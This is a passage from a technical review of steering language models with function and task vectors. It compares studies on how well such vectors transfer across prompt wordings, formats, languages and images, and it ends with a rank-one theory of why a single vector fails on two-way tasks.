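The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted how well they transferred. The task alone explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 points. An earlier study by Nadaf, with three tasks and one model, had found that more similar vectors transferred worse, with a correlation of −0.57. With 12 tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13.

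The eight vectors for spelling words backwards were more alike than those for any other task, with a single component explaining 80 per cent of their variance on average, yet steering failed on this task in most models. Conversely, Opiełka and colleagues found that nearly perpendicular vectors can make a model perform the same task.

### What the test prompts already give away

Nearly all of the 96 templates name their task, and the few that don't, such as "Yesterday I walk, so I", strongly imply it. Nadaf did this so that no two tasks would share a template, which corrected a flaw in the earlier study. But because the prompt already indicates the task, with words such as "What is the antonym of", the vector never has to supply this information.

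The recipe makes this problem worse because the bare prompts it subtracts also name the task, so some of the task information cancels out. What remains may largely be a tendency to answer immediately in one word. A vector for that tendency would transfer very well between wordings for every task.

For example, base Llama scored only 8 per cent on capitals with wordings like "The capital of France is". Five examples raised the score to 84 per cent, so the model must have stored far more capitals than the first score suggests. Without examples, it presumably continued the sentence in some other way. A vector could raise accuracy to 63 per cent on new wordings just by preventing those other continuations.

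Putting a vector into a prompt that names a different task would separate the two explanations. If the plural vector made a model answer "What is the antonym of cat?" with "cats", the vector would have to contain the task. None of the 4,032 pairs tests this, because they all keep the task the same. The synonym sentence in the 2023 experiments and the conflicting examples that Hendel and colleagues used are tests of this kind. Both supported the presence of task information, but they used vectors made by other methods and from prompts that didn't name the task, so they can't settle what Nadaf's vectors contain.

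Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which inflates accuracy for the reasons given in the previous section. Both columns of vector results in the table benefit from this, so the small gap between them is probably real. But the gain over prompts without a vector is overstated, because those prompts have no settings to tune. The experiment also does not show whether a layer and strength that suit one wording would work on another.

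Steering worked best on tasks that the models could already partly do, so the vector can contribute little even when accuracy on a new wording is high. In base Llama, the model scored 65.6 per cent on other wordings with the Spanish vectors, but it scored 56 per cent without any vector. Accuracy improved most on capitals (55 points), followed by plurals (44), while synonyms and Spanish gained only about 10 points each.

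### An instruction or an answer

The case for transfer would be stronger if the vector worked like an instruction that later layers could apply to any input than if it simply made certain answer words more likely. The evidence on this is of several kinds, some better than others.

The best evidence that later layers process function vectors comes from varying the layer where they are added. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work when added in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect near the end. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy fell sharply after about layer 48. The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector that directly raised the scores of answer words should work just as well when added late. The drop suggests that later layers must process the vector for it to work. Nadaf also found that early injection worked best. In base Llama, which has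 32 layers, the best layer was between 6 and 7 on average for capitals and 11 for antonyms.

Another test uses the logit lens to convert the vector into words. This method takes a vector from an earlier point in the model and applies the model's final step, which turns the stream into word scores. Nadaf applied it to the task vectors and found that, on average, 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of the 50 top-scoring tokens were correct outputs for the task, depending on the model. Even past-tense vectors that steered the model with over 90 per cent accuracy gave fragments such as "aber" and "aday".

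Todd and colleagues had obtained more sensible words from GPT-J. The plural vector gave "cards" and "helmets", the capitals vector gave "Moscow" and "Bangkok", and the antonym vector gave words that suggest reversal, such as "negate", but the French vector gave nonsense. The two papers used different methods and models, which may explain the difference. Both papers conclude that the top words are not what makes the vector work.

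The artificial antonym vector in the previous section matched only the top 100 words and mostly failed. A second one, which matched the scores of all 50,000 tokens, reached 39.6 per cent, not far below the real vector. But 50,000 scores nearly determine the direction of a vector with 4,096 numbers, so this second vector was probably close to a copy of the real one.

Nadaf's main finding is that steering can succeed where the logit lens fails to reveal the answer. Nadaf applied the lens to the residual stream at every layer, on prompts without a vector, and counted it as successful if the right word was among the top ten for more than 10 per cent of queries. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the lens failed at every layer but steering worked. The most striking case was capitals in base Llama, where steering reached 88 per cent accuracy with the best wording and the lens never exceeded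 5.6 per cent. The lens succeeded where steering failed in only three combinations.

A low reading on prompts without a vector is not very surprising, because base Llama rarely named the capital on those prompts. The reading after the injection is more relevant, and for capitals it was still at most 7.8 per cent. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vector acts by routes the lens can't detect, perhaps by changing what the attention heads attend to.

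A simpler explanation is that the two measures probably disagree because they count different things. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own prediction of the next token, so the right capital would have to appear there if the steered model were about to write it. But the lens measure counts only the answer's first token in the next position, while the steering score accepts the answer anywhere in the next five tokens. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass on steering and fail on the lens. The widest gap, 96 per cent against 4.7, was for first letters in instruction-tuned Llama, the task on which the steering score is easiest to satisfy by accident.

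In Mistral, the lens could often decode the answer after steering. In the instruction-tuned version, its success rate on the colours of objects rose from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. Nadaf suggests that vectors work by a different mechanism in Mistral than in Llama and Gemma. That is possible, but the models may also differ in how soon they begin the answer, and the lens results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

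Nadaf also tried two stronger decoders. A version of the lens with a correction trained for each layer made almost no difference. The other was a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the stream on prompts without a vector. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on randomly reassigned answers, to measure how well it could do without the real link between question and answer. The network trained on the real answers did clearly better in five of the ten cases. On first letters in instruction-tuned Gemma, its top ten included the right answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the control.

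The other five cases remained unreadable, but three of them came from the colour task. That task has so few colours that the control network already scored 88 per cent or more, which left little room for the real network to do better. These three cases are therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

On tasks where the lens eventually worked, the answer typically became readable 12 layers after the best layer for injecting the vector. A monitor that searched the early layers for answer words would miss even a successful injection. This again fits a vector that starts a computation and doesn't contain its result.

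### Results across 36 models

The evidence above comes from only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages.

They injected each vector into prompts with no examples and divided the resulting accuracy by the same model's accuracy with five examples. A score of 90 per cent means the model was 90 per cent as accurate with the vector as with the examples. For function vectors, they first stayed close to the original settings, with a strength of 1 and a small number of heads. They then searched over eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64, and eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024. In every case they used the layer that worked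 best. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached each level.

| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors failed to recover even half of the five-example accuracy in most combinations. After a search over roughly 2,000 settings, about a quarter of combinations still fell short. The search chose the settings that scored best on 50 test words, so its results overstate how well the vectors work. The remaining failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this bias, while the successes are less certain.

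The results followed few clear patterns. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models with function vectors, as in Nadaf's experiments, but worse with task vectors. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found nothing that explained which models could be steered.

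A few heads can carry a task in some models but not in others. In GPT-J, two heads were enough to get nearly the best result on capitals. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the capitals vector had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also tended to need more heads than the other tasks. The original method for building these vectors may have looked more reliable than it is because its developers worked it out on models like GPT-J.

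The two larger studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Da Silva and colleagues tested whether a vector works at all, without varying the wording. Nadaf mostly tested whether a vector that works on one wording also works on others, and counted it as working if it scored above 10 per cent. Many vectors can fail even if those that work on one wording also work on others.

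Nadaf's results are even closer to those of Da Silva and colleagues when measured by the stricter standard, 90 per cent of the five-example accuracy. In base Llama, vectors met this standard on five of the nine tasks in the earlier table when the wording stayed the same, which is near the 52 per cent that Da Silva and colleagues found after their search. On new wordings, vectors met it on only three tasks: antonyms, plurals and first letters. They no longer met it on past tenses and Spanish. Nine tasks in one model are too few for a precise comparison, but transfer looks less complete on this measure than the average loss of 4.3 points suggests.

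Translation from English suggests another reason for the difference. Da Silva and colleagues found it hard to steer in many models, while Nadaf's Spanish vectors scored 80 to 91 per cent on their own wordings in all six models. A prompt like "The Spanish word for dog is" already specifies the language. The bare question-and-answer format that Todd and colleagues introduced does not, so the vector has to supply both the task and the language. The good results across wordings may therefore depend partly on information already in the prompts.

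The studies also build their vectors differently. Gemma-2-9B was among the easiest models to steer with Nadaf's mean-difference vectors. Da Silva and colleagues used function vectors and had mixed results on the Gemma 2 family, with especially poor results on the 27-billion-parameter version. One kind of vector may work on a model where another fails, so a failure in their study doesn't prove that the model has no usable direction for the task.

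## Transfer across formats, languages and ways of stating a task

In all of Nadaf's templates, the answer itself follows the prompt, as "slow" follows "The opposite of fast is". In a multiple-choice question, the model instead has to compare several options and reply with a letter. The examples in a prompt can also be in French, or an instruction can replace them. These changes can affect task directions much more than rewording does.

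### Function vectors from three prompt formats

Opiełka and colleagues extracted function vectors for seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, a word's category ("apple" gives "fruit") and the effect of a cause ("rain" gives "wet"). They wrote prompts for each relation in three formats:

- five questions with answers in English, followed by a query
- the same layout in French or Spanish
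- three multiple-choice questions with answers in English, followed by a fourth question

One multiple-choice antonym question gave the word "unveil" and four options, and the right answer was "(d)", for "conceal". There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all. The team ran them through four models, the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

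They chose the heads using Todd and colleagues' causal scoring, but averaged the scores over all three formats, so a head that mattered only for English lists would rank lower than one that mattered in all three.

Even so, the vectors grouped by format. In Llama 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they came from seven different relations. Vectors for a single relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. So an antonym vector was much closer to a synonym vector from the same type of question than to an antonym vector from the other type. These figures treat English and French lists as the same type, so a difference in language doesn't explain the near-perpendicular result.

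Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the difference arose simply because one format requires a word and the other a letter. They removed the letters from the options, so that the model had to write out "conceal", and the multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate group.

The same heads seem to write a task in different directions depending on the format. To check whether formats differ only because they use different heads, Opiełka and colleagues examined just the three heads in Llama 70B that ranked in the top ten for all three formats. Within the multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs grouped by relation, so they carried information about the task. But for any one relation, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were still nearly perpendicular. The researchers therefore propose writing a function vector as a(f, φ), where f is the relation and φ is the format,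 instead of assuming one vector for each relation.

They also argue that the cosine would reveal any abstract antonym component the formats shared, but that holds only if the component is large. A small shared component can trigger the task and still leave the cosine near zero, as with the invented vectors (2, 8, 0) and (2, 0, 8) earlier. The cosine of 0.90 between different relations suggests that the relation-specific parts are small compared with what all prompts of one type share.

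### Finding heads that ignore the format

Causal scoring finds heads that affect the answer, whether or not their outputs are similar across formats. To find heads whose outputs are similar, Opiełka and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, to each head.

1. Record the head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, which gives 550,725 values.
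3. Label each pair 1 if the two prompts have the same relation, whatever their formats, and 0 if they don't.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the similarities and the labels. This measures how consistently the pairs labelled 1 rank above the pairs labelled 0 when all pairs are in order of similarity.

This invented example has two heads and four prompts that test antonyms and synonyms, each as an English list and as multiple choice (MC).

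| Pair of prompts | Label | Similarity, head A | Similarity, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym list, antonym MC | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Synonym list, synonym MC | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Antonym list, synonym list | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym MC, synonym MC | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym list, synonym MC | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Synonym list, antonym MC | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For head A, both pairs labelled 1 are at the top of the order, and the correlation is 0.83. This is the highest possible value here because every label is either 0 or 1, so many are tied. Head B responds mainly to format. Its pairs labelled 1 fall in the middle of the order, and its correlation is 0.

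The team ranked all heads by this score and summed the outputs of the top few to make concept vectors. These vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format. In Llama 70B, concept vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.90 for function vectors.

The two rankings had mostly different heads at the top, although both kinds of head tend to be in similar layers. The table shows how many heads were near the top of both.

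| Model | Shared among top 5 | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two sets of heads are mostly different, but they overlap more than chance would predict. Llama 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about ten, and these two shared 28. A head that is useful for the task is more likely than average to represent the relation consistently, but the few heads with the largest causal effects are not the ones with the most consistent outputs.

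### An antonym for "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues then tested the effect of injecting the vectors when prompts contained conflicting examples. Each prompt had three examples of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, then an English word. Without a vector, the models tended to continue with French. The team injected the vectors to steer the models back to the first relation and measured the change in the probability of the right English answer.

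In one antonym prompt whose final word was "salty", Llama 70B gave a 49 per cent probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2 per cent to "sweet". The next table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with each vector, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English lists | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
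| French lists | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The French-derived function vector still produced an antonym, but in the wrong language, which counts as a failure under the scoring. "Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The multiple-choice function vector did worse, since it mainly made the model output an opening bracket. All three concept vectors made "sweet" the most likely answer.

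This is a single prompt, but the wider results have a similar pattern. Function vectors had the largest effects when they came from English lists, and often lost much of their effect when they came from French lists or, especially, multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source. In the two larger models, French-derived function vectors substantially raised the probability of the French translation across relations, and Spanish-derived vectors raised it almost as much. This suggests that the vectors carry a general signal for "foreign language", and that the French examples in the test prompt then specify French.

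Concept vectors have consistent effects partly because the team chose heads whose outputs were similar across formats, and similar vectors usually have similar effects. This selection did not guarantee that the shared effect would be to produce an antonym, so the antonym result is more informative than the consistency.

A further experiment tested whether the English-derived concept vectors represent "antonym" or "English antonym". The prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. For "vivo" (alive), the right answer was "muerto" (dead). Concept vectors from English lists steered the models towards Spanish antonyms, so the vectors seem to supply the relation while the prompt determines the language. The effects of both kinds of vector were smaller than in the English version.

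Concept vectors, however, have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. Unlike function vectors, they apparently can't start a task that the prompt doesn't mention. The "salty" prompt already contained three antonym pairs, so the vector only had to strengthen that evidence relative to the French examples.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or they might be a rarely needed backup. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two. In either case, the most format-independent direction they found works poorly for making a model do something new.

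### Instructions instead of examples

Davidson and colleagues kept the queries open-ended and changed how the prompt states the task. They gave Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, examples of about 50 tasks and had it write instructions for them. Some instructions were short ("Provide the capital city for the given country") and some were several lines long. For each task, they kept the five instructions that worked best in the model they were studying.

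Causal scoring needs a version of the prompt that doesn't convey the task, and an instruction has no labels to shuffle. The researchers instead replaced the instruction with a random string of tokens about as probable as the original, a snippet of Wikipedia of similar length, or an instruction for a different task. For example, the model might see "Based in Toledo" or "Change to past state" instead of "Create an opposing term". All three substitutes gave similar sets of heads, and the researchers averaged the scores.

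The four main models (base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters) were right 8 to 15 per cent of the time on average without examples or instructions. Vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy above 50 per cent in the best models. The written instructions themselves gave 71 to 85 per cent, so the vectors did not reproduce a good part of the instructions' effect. Base Llama-3.1-8B gained much less than the others, at least at the fixed layer used for the main results.

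The heads that matter most for instructions overlap with those that matter most for examples, but the two sets are mostly different. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models, whereas two random sets would usually share one or none. The models also relied more heavily on a few heads when given examples. The top 20 heads for examples had an average causal effect two to five times as large as that of the top 20 for instructions.

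To test whether the heads are interchangeable, Davidson and colleagues chose heads using one kind of prompt and recorded their outputs on the other. All of these mixed vectors did worse than vectors built from a single kind of prompt. The drop was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples. Apparently, the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, but the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions.

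OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training, provides further evidence that learning from examples is more basic. Example-derived vectors worked well in every version. Instruction-derived vectors were weaker in the base model and improved after two stages of fine-tuning, first on sample responses and then on preferences between responses. In some base models, an instruction-derived vector from the fine-tuned version worked nearly as well as in that version. Those base models could evidently do the task when given the vector, but were less able to form a good one from the instruction.

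In three of the four main models, adding the vector from examples and the vector from instructions together worked better than adding either one alone. The exception was again base Llama-3.1-8B, for which the chosen layer was a poor one. Adding two vectors also makes a larger change to the residual stream, so the team ran a control in which they added the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding the two different vectors, so some of the benefit came from the larger change rather than from additional information. The control did less well at the best layers and on test prompts unlike those that produced the vector, which suggests that some of the benefit also came from information that only one of the two vectors contains.

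Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) avoided this problem by averaging vectors in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. They worked with models that accept both images and text, and overwrote the residual stream with a task vector, as Hendel and colleagues had done. In the one model where they tried averaging, a vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five examples, and the average of the two worked better than either. The average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two, so greater vector length can't explain the gain. The instruction may have added information, or it may have diluted features specific to the five examples.

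Luo and colleagues nonetheless conclude, contrary to Davidson and colleagues, that instructions and examples lead to one shared task vector that is the same across formats. The disagreement arises partly because the two papers measured different things. Davidson and colleagues found few shared heads, but this doesn't rule out a shared vector, because different heads can write to the same direction in the residual stream. The evidence for invariance from Luo and colleagues is also indirect. It rests largely on successful transfer, and vectors that point in different directions can both transfer.

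### Vectors from one language in another

Translation can test whether a task direction depends on language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) used three small multilingual models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and made separate vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs. They gave the models 120 other English words, with no examples, and checked how the correct translations into ten languages ranked among all possible next tokens.

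Each vector improved the average rank of the correct word in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which none of the vectors came from. Adding a vector to Llama-3.2-3B promoted several translations of "password". The Spanish "contraseña" gained 21 percentage points, and Chinese, Japanese and Czech words gained about half a point each. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream lowered the rank of correct translations in other languages too. Scores on general tests, such as reading comprehension and common sense, changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

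The heads overlapped much more here than in the comparison of instructions and examples. Six to eight of the top ten heads for each translation direction were the same in every direction.

Rank is a lenient measure because, as Laiyk and colleagues point out, a word can rise from 10,000th place to 5,000th and still have no chance of appearing in the output. The languages with the largest gains, such as Arabic and Hindi, were also those whose words started lowest. The results show that part of a French translation vector represents something like "translate", but not that the vector would make a model write Hindi.

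Opiełka and colleagues found much the same thing when Spanish-derived vectors promoted French words, but they treat it as a defect. The difference comes from the task. A signal for "foreign language" interferes when a model should give an English antonym, but helps when it should translate. Even then, a vector that promotes every language at once doesn't specify which one to translate into, so the prompt has to.

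In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task of identifying the emotions in a sentence. They extracted a vector from examples in each of five languages and injected each vector into prompts in all five. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on prompts that describe the task but contain no examples. The scores are macro-F1 (maximum 100), which penalizes both missed emotions and false alarms and is averaged over the emotions. The last column is the mean over the other four source languages.

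| Language of the test sentence | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vector from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 71.6 |

The language a vector came from hardly mattered. The team also tried a more confusing prompt, which left out the task description and listed colours and countries alongside the emotions. Without a vector, Qwen scored almost zero in most languages and might answer "yellow". With a vector from any of the five languages, it scored at least 45 on English sentences. The vectors were also very similar across languages, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

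However, the language changed less than these results suggest. In the German prompts that the paper prints, only the sentence is in German. The headings, the list of emotions and the possible answers are in English, so the model always chooses from the same English words. Much of the similarity between the vectors could come from this shared English text. The experiment is good evidence that a vector works on input in a new language, but it doesn't test whether the vector still works when the answers must be in that language too.

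Xue and colleagues also added vectors to prompts that already had five examples. When the examples and the vector came from the same source language, scores rose in 21 of 25 combinations of source and test language and fell by up to 1.7 points in the other four. The largest gain was for English examples with German test sentences, from 45.2 to 59.1. These results are slightly more mixed than the consistent gains Xue and colleagues describe.

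### From text to images

Task vectors can carry over from text to images. Luo and colleagues extracted them from written examples such as "Common Dolphin: calf" and injected them into prompts that contained only an image. Averaged over six tasks, this raised accuracy in Idefics2, their best model, from 1 to 51 per cent. Putting the written examples in the prompt gave only 18 per cent, because the model tended to describe the image instead of doing the task. Vectors for behaviours and concepts also transfer, but results differ on whether this depends on the text and image vectors having similar directions. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Xing, Liu and colleagues found that emotion vectors from stories and from pictures had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, yet had similar effects on how models interpreted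 faces. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports transfer in both directions for concepts such as emotion and object size, and finds that the vectors that transfer best tend to point the same way. The gains can be small on harder tasks. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), vectors from text-only reasoning problems raised average scores on image-and-text tests by less than 2 points, from 66.6 to 68.3 in one model and from 67.8 to 69.0 in another.

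### Why a new format does more damage than a new wording

The experiments changed very different things. Nadaf's vectors lost only 2 to 6 points on average when the wording changed, while a multiple-choice function vector could make a model output an opening bracket.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Words around the query | The answer, and a prompt that indicates the task | Small loss on most tasks |
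| Xue and colleagues | Language of the sentence | English labels and layout | Almost no loss |
| Davidson and colleagues | Examples or an instruction | The query and the answer | Both kinds of vector work, mostly through different heads |
| Opiełka and colleagues, French | Language of questions and answers | Layout and relation | Right relation, often in French |
| Opiełka and colleagues, multiple choice | Layout, options and form of the answer | Relation | Often little of the intended effect |

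Transfer works best when the model has to produce the same answer in both contexts. A function vector comes from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer, so it probably contains information about the answer's form as well as the task. That extra information does no harm across Nadaf's templates, which all require the same word, but it hurts transfer when the old context needed a French word or a letter and the new one needs an English word. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiple-choice vectors formed a separate group even when the answers were words. Comparing four options may be a different computation from recalling an antonym.

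How the vector is built may matter as much as which prompts are used. Nadaf's subtraction cancels much of what is specific to a template, because both groups of prompts use the same one. Opiełka and colleagues add up average head outputs without subtracting anything, so the format stays in the vector. Applying Nadaf's subtraction to multiple-choice prompts would show how much of the damage comes from the method, but neither paper includes that experiment.

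The tests also differ in difficulty. Nadaf's prompts indicate the right task, and the reported score for each vector uses the layer and strength that worked best for it. In the "salty" prompt, the most recent examples point to the wrong task. That test used a strength of 10 for every vector in Llama 70B and the layer that worked best for the English-derived vector, so a multiple-choice vector might have done better with its own settings.

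Another experiment in the same paper provides some evidence for this. Opiełka and colleagues repeated the causal scoring across formats, substituting each head's average output from one format into a prompt in another, without using a large steering strength. The table shows the average gain in the probability of the right answer from the single most effective head in Llama 70B, in percentage points.

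| Source of the head's output | Into English lists | Into French lists | Into multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lists | – | 22 | 2 |
| French lists | 41 | – | 1 |
| Multiple choice | 23 | 12 | – |

Outputs from multiple-choice prompts clearly helped the model with English lists, even though the function vectors from the two formats are nearly perpendicular. The multiple-choice outputs therefore contained the information needed for transfer, but multiplying the sum of five heads by 10 may have let the bracket signal mask it. Outputs from English lists gave almost no help with multiple-choice prompts. The correct option was in a random position, so an average output couldn't indicate which letter to choose, and the model still had to compare the options. None of the most effective heads in these tests was a top concept-vector head.

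## Theoretical limits on what one vector can express

Most of the failures described so far depended on the new context or on how researchers made the vector. Some tasks may be impossible to express with a single vector in any context. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that such tasks exist and use a simplified model to predict which ones.

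### A vector as one blended example

Dong and colleagues conjecture that in the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", the vector at the final arrow is a weighted sum of the three examples' representations. They also conjecture that the vector works like a single worked example when injected into another prompt. Injecting it into "big →" would then be equivalent to adding one example that blends hot–cold, up–down and day–night. They first called this the linear combination conjecture. The conference version (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) refers instead to "representative demonstrations", which is less specific about how the examples combine.

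There is good evidence that a function vector is a blend of vectors from the individual examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues restricted attention in Gemma 2 2B so that the last token could attend to only one example and the query, which gave them a separate function vector for each example. They then combined these vectors using one fitted weight for each position in the prompt, with the same weights for every prompt. The weighted sums had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real function vectors, and injecting them recovered most of the effect. This is partly expected, because an attention head's output is already a weighted sum over earlier tokens. The weights also depend on the content of the examples. When some examples fit two different rules, the heads attend more to the examples that fit only one.

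This evidence does not establish that the blend acts like a single example, which is the other half of the conjecture. The limit on what a vector can express follows from that half.

### Why one example gives a rank-one rule

In the simplified setting, each word is a vector x of d numbers, the task is a d × d matrix W, and the right answer is y = Wx. A prompt contains example pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a query q, and the model has to work out Wq without being given W.

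The transformer in this theory has only linear attention layers. Ordinary attention converts its scores into positive weights that add up to 1, while linear attention uses the raw scores, which makes the mathematics manageable. Earlier work had shown that one such layer can perform a step of gradient descent on an estimate of W. Apart from a scaling factor, the estimate after one step is

W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

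and the model's answer is

W′q = y₁(x₁ · q) + y₂(x₂ · q) + … + yₙ(xₙ · q)

The answer is a mixture of the example answers, and each one counts for more when its input resembles the query.

Dong and colleagues add a blank token between each x and y to represent the arrow. They show that training can settle on a solution in which the first layer joins each input to its answer and writes a weighted sum of all the examples at each arrow. With weights β₁ to βₙ, the vector at the last arrow contains the blended pair

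x\* = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and y\* = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

Injecting this vector into a prompt with no examples gives the model only one pair to learn from, so its estimate becomes W′ = y\*x\*ᵀ.

This matrix has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Here every output is a multiple of y\*, and the query affects only the size and sign of the multiple. Each additional example can raise the rank by one, up to d.

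The blend contains both answers but loses the information about which input each belongs to. Suppose that the task swaps two coordinates, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). With both examples in the prompt, W′ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and performs the swap correctly. An equal blend of the two examples has x\* = (1, 1) and y\* = (1, 1), so both rows of W′ are (1, 1). W′ then sends both inputs to (1, 1), which points halfway between the two right answers.

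### Why a rank-one rule can't run both ways

The swap is a two-way task, which combines a mapping with its inverse (Dong and colleagues call these bijection tasks). Another example is "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". Every input has exactly one right answer, so the prompt is not ambiguous.

If a rank-one matrix W sends a nonzero vector x to y and sends y back to x, then y = x or y = −x.

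The proof is short. All of W's outputs are multiples of a single vector. Both x and y are outputs, so y = cx for some number c. It follows that

x = Wy = W(cx) = c(Wx) = cy = c²x

Since x is not zero, c² = 1, and c is either 1 or −1.

Both cases are possible. The matrix xxᵀ/|x|² sends x to itself, and its negative sends x to −x and −x to x. Dong and colleagues treat copying as an example of the first case and antonyms as an example of the second, so they predict that a single task vector will work for those two tasks and fail on other two-way tasks.

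### The test on Llama-7B

They tested this on Llama-7B with ten-example prompts and with task vectors taken from such prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "One way" means the direction in which the task is written, such as English to French.

| Task | One way, examples | One way, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case – upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
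| English – French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| English – Italian | 84 | 78 | 70 | 47 |
| English – Spanish | 92 | 88 | 64 | 43 |
| "go" – "going" | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| "go" – "went" | 98 | 91 | 52 | 33 |
| "go" – "gone" | 82 | 82 | 55 | 33 |
| Singular – plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| Copying a letter | | | 100 | 98 |
| Antonyms | | | 83 | 73 |

Case swapping is the clearest result because the model made no mistakes with examples in the prompt. With the vector, it still produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. This closely resembles the blend in the invented example.

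Several other rows are weaker evidence because their tasks are hard even without the restriction to one vector. With examples in the prompt, the model got only 52 to 55 per cent on the two-way versions of French, "went" and "gone", perhaps partly because ten examples split between two directions leave only about five for each. Still, switching to two-way tasks reduced accuracy more with the vectors than with the examples. In the first eight rows, the vectors kept 89 to 101 per cent of the examples' accuracy one way, but only 51 to 67 per cent both ways. The drop was much smaller for copying and antonyms, as predicted.

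### How far the proof applies to real models

Taken literally, the rank-one limit would also rule out many one-way tasks that work. If every output were a multiple of one vector, the model couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, yet Llama-7B did so with 91 per cent accuracy. Under the same limit, the model also couldn't copy 26 letters, because the matrix xxᵀ/|x|² copies only x and its multiples. Copying every possible input requires a full-rank matrix. The proposition concerns one pair at a time, while the experiment used whole alphabets and vocabularies.

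A real model must therefore rely heavily on its nonlinear layers and the knowledge stored in its weights. Once the theory allows for those, the proof no longer shows that one vector cannot express two-way tasks. The success on antonyms is also doubtful support for the case y = −x, because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and language models tend to give them similar vectors, not opposite ones.

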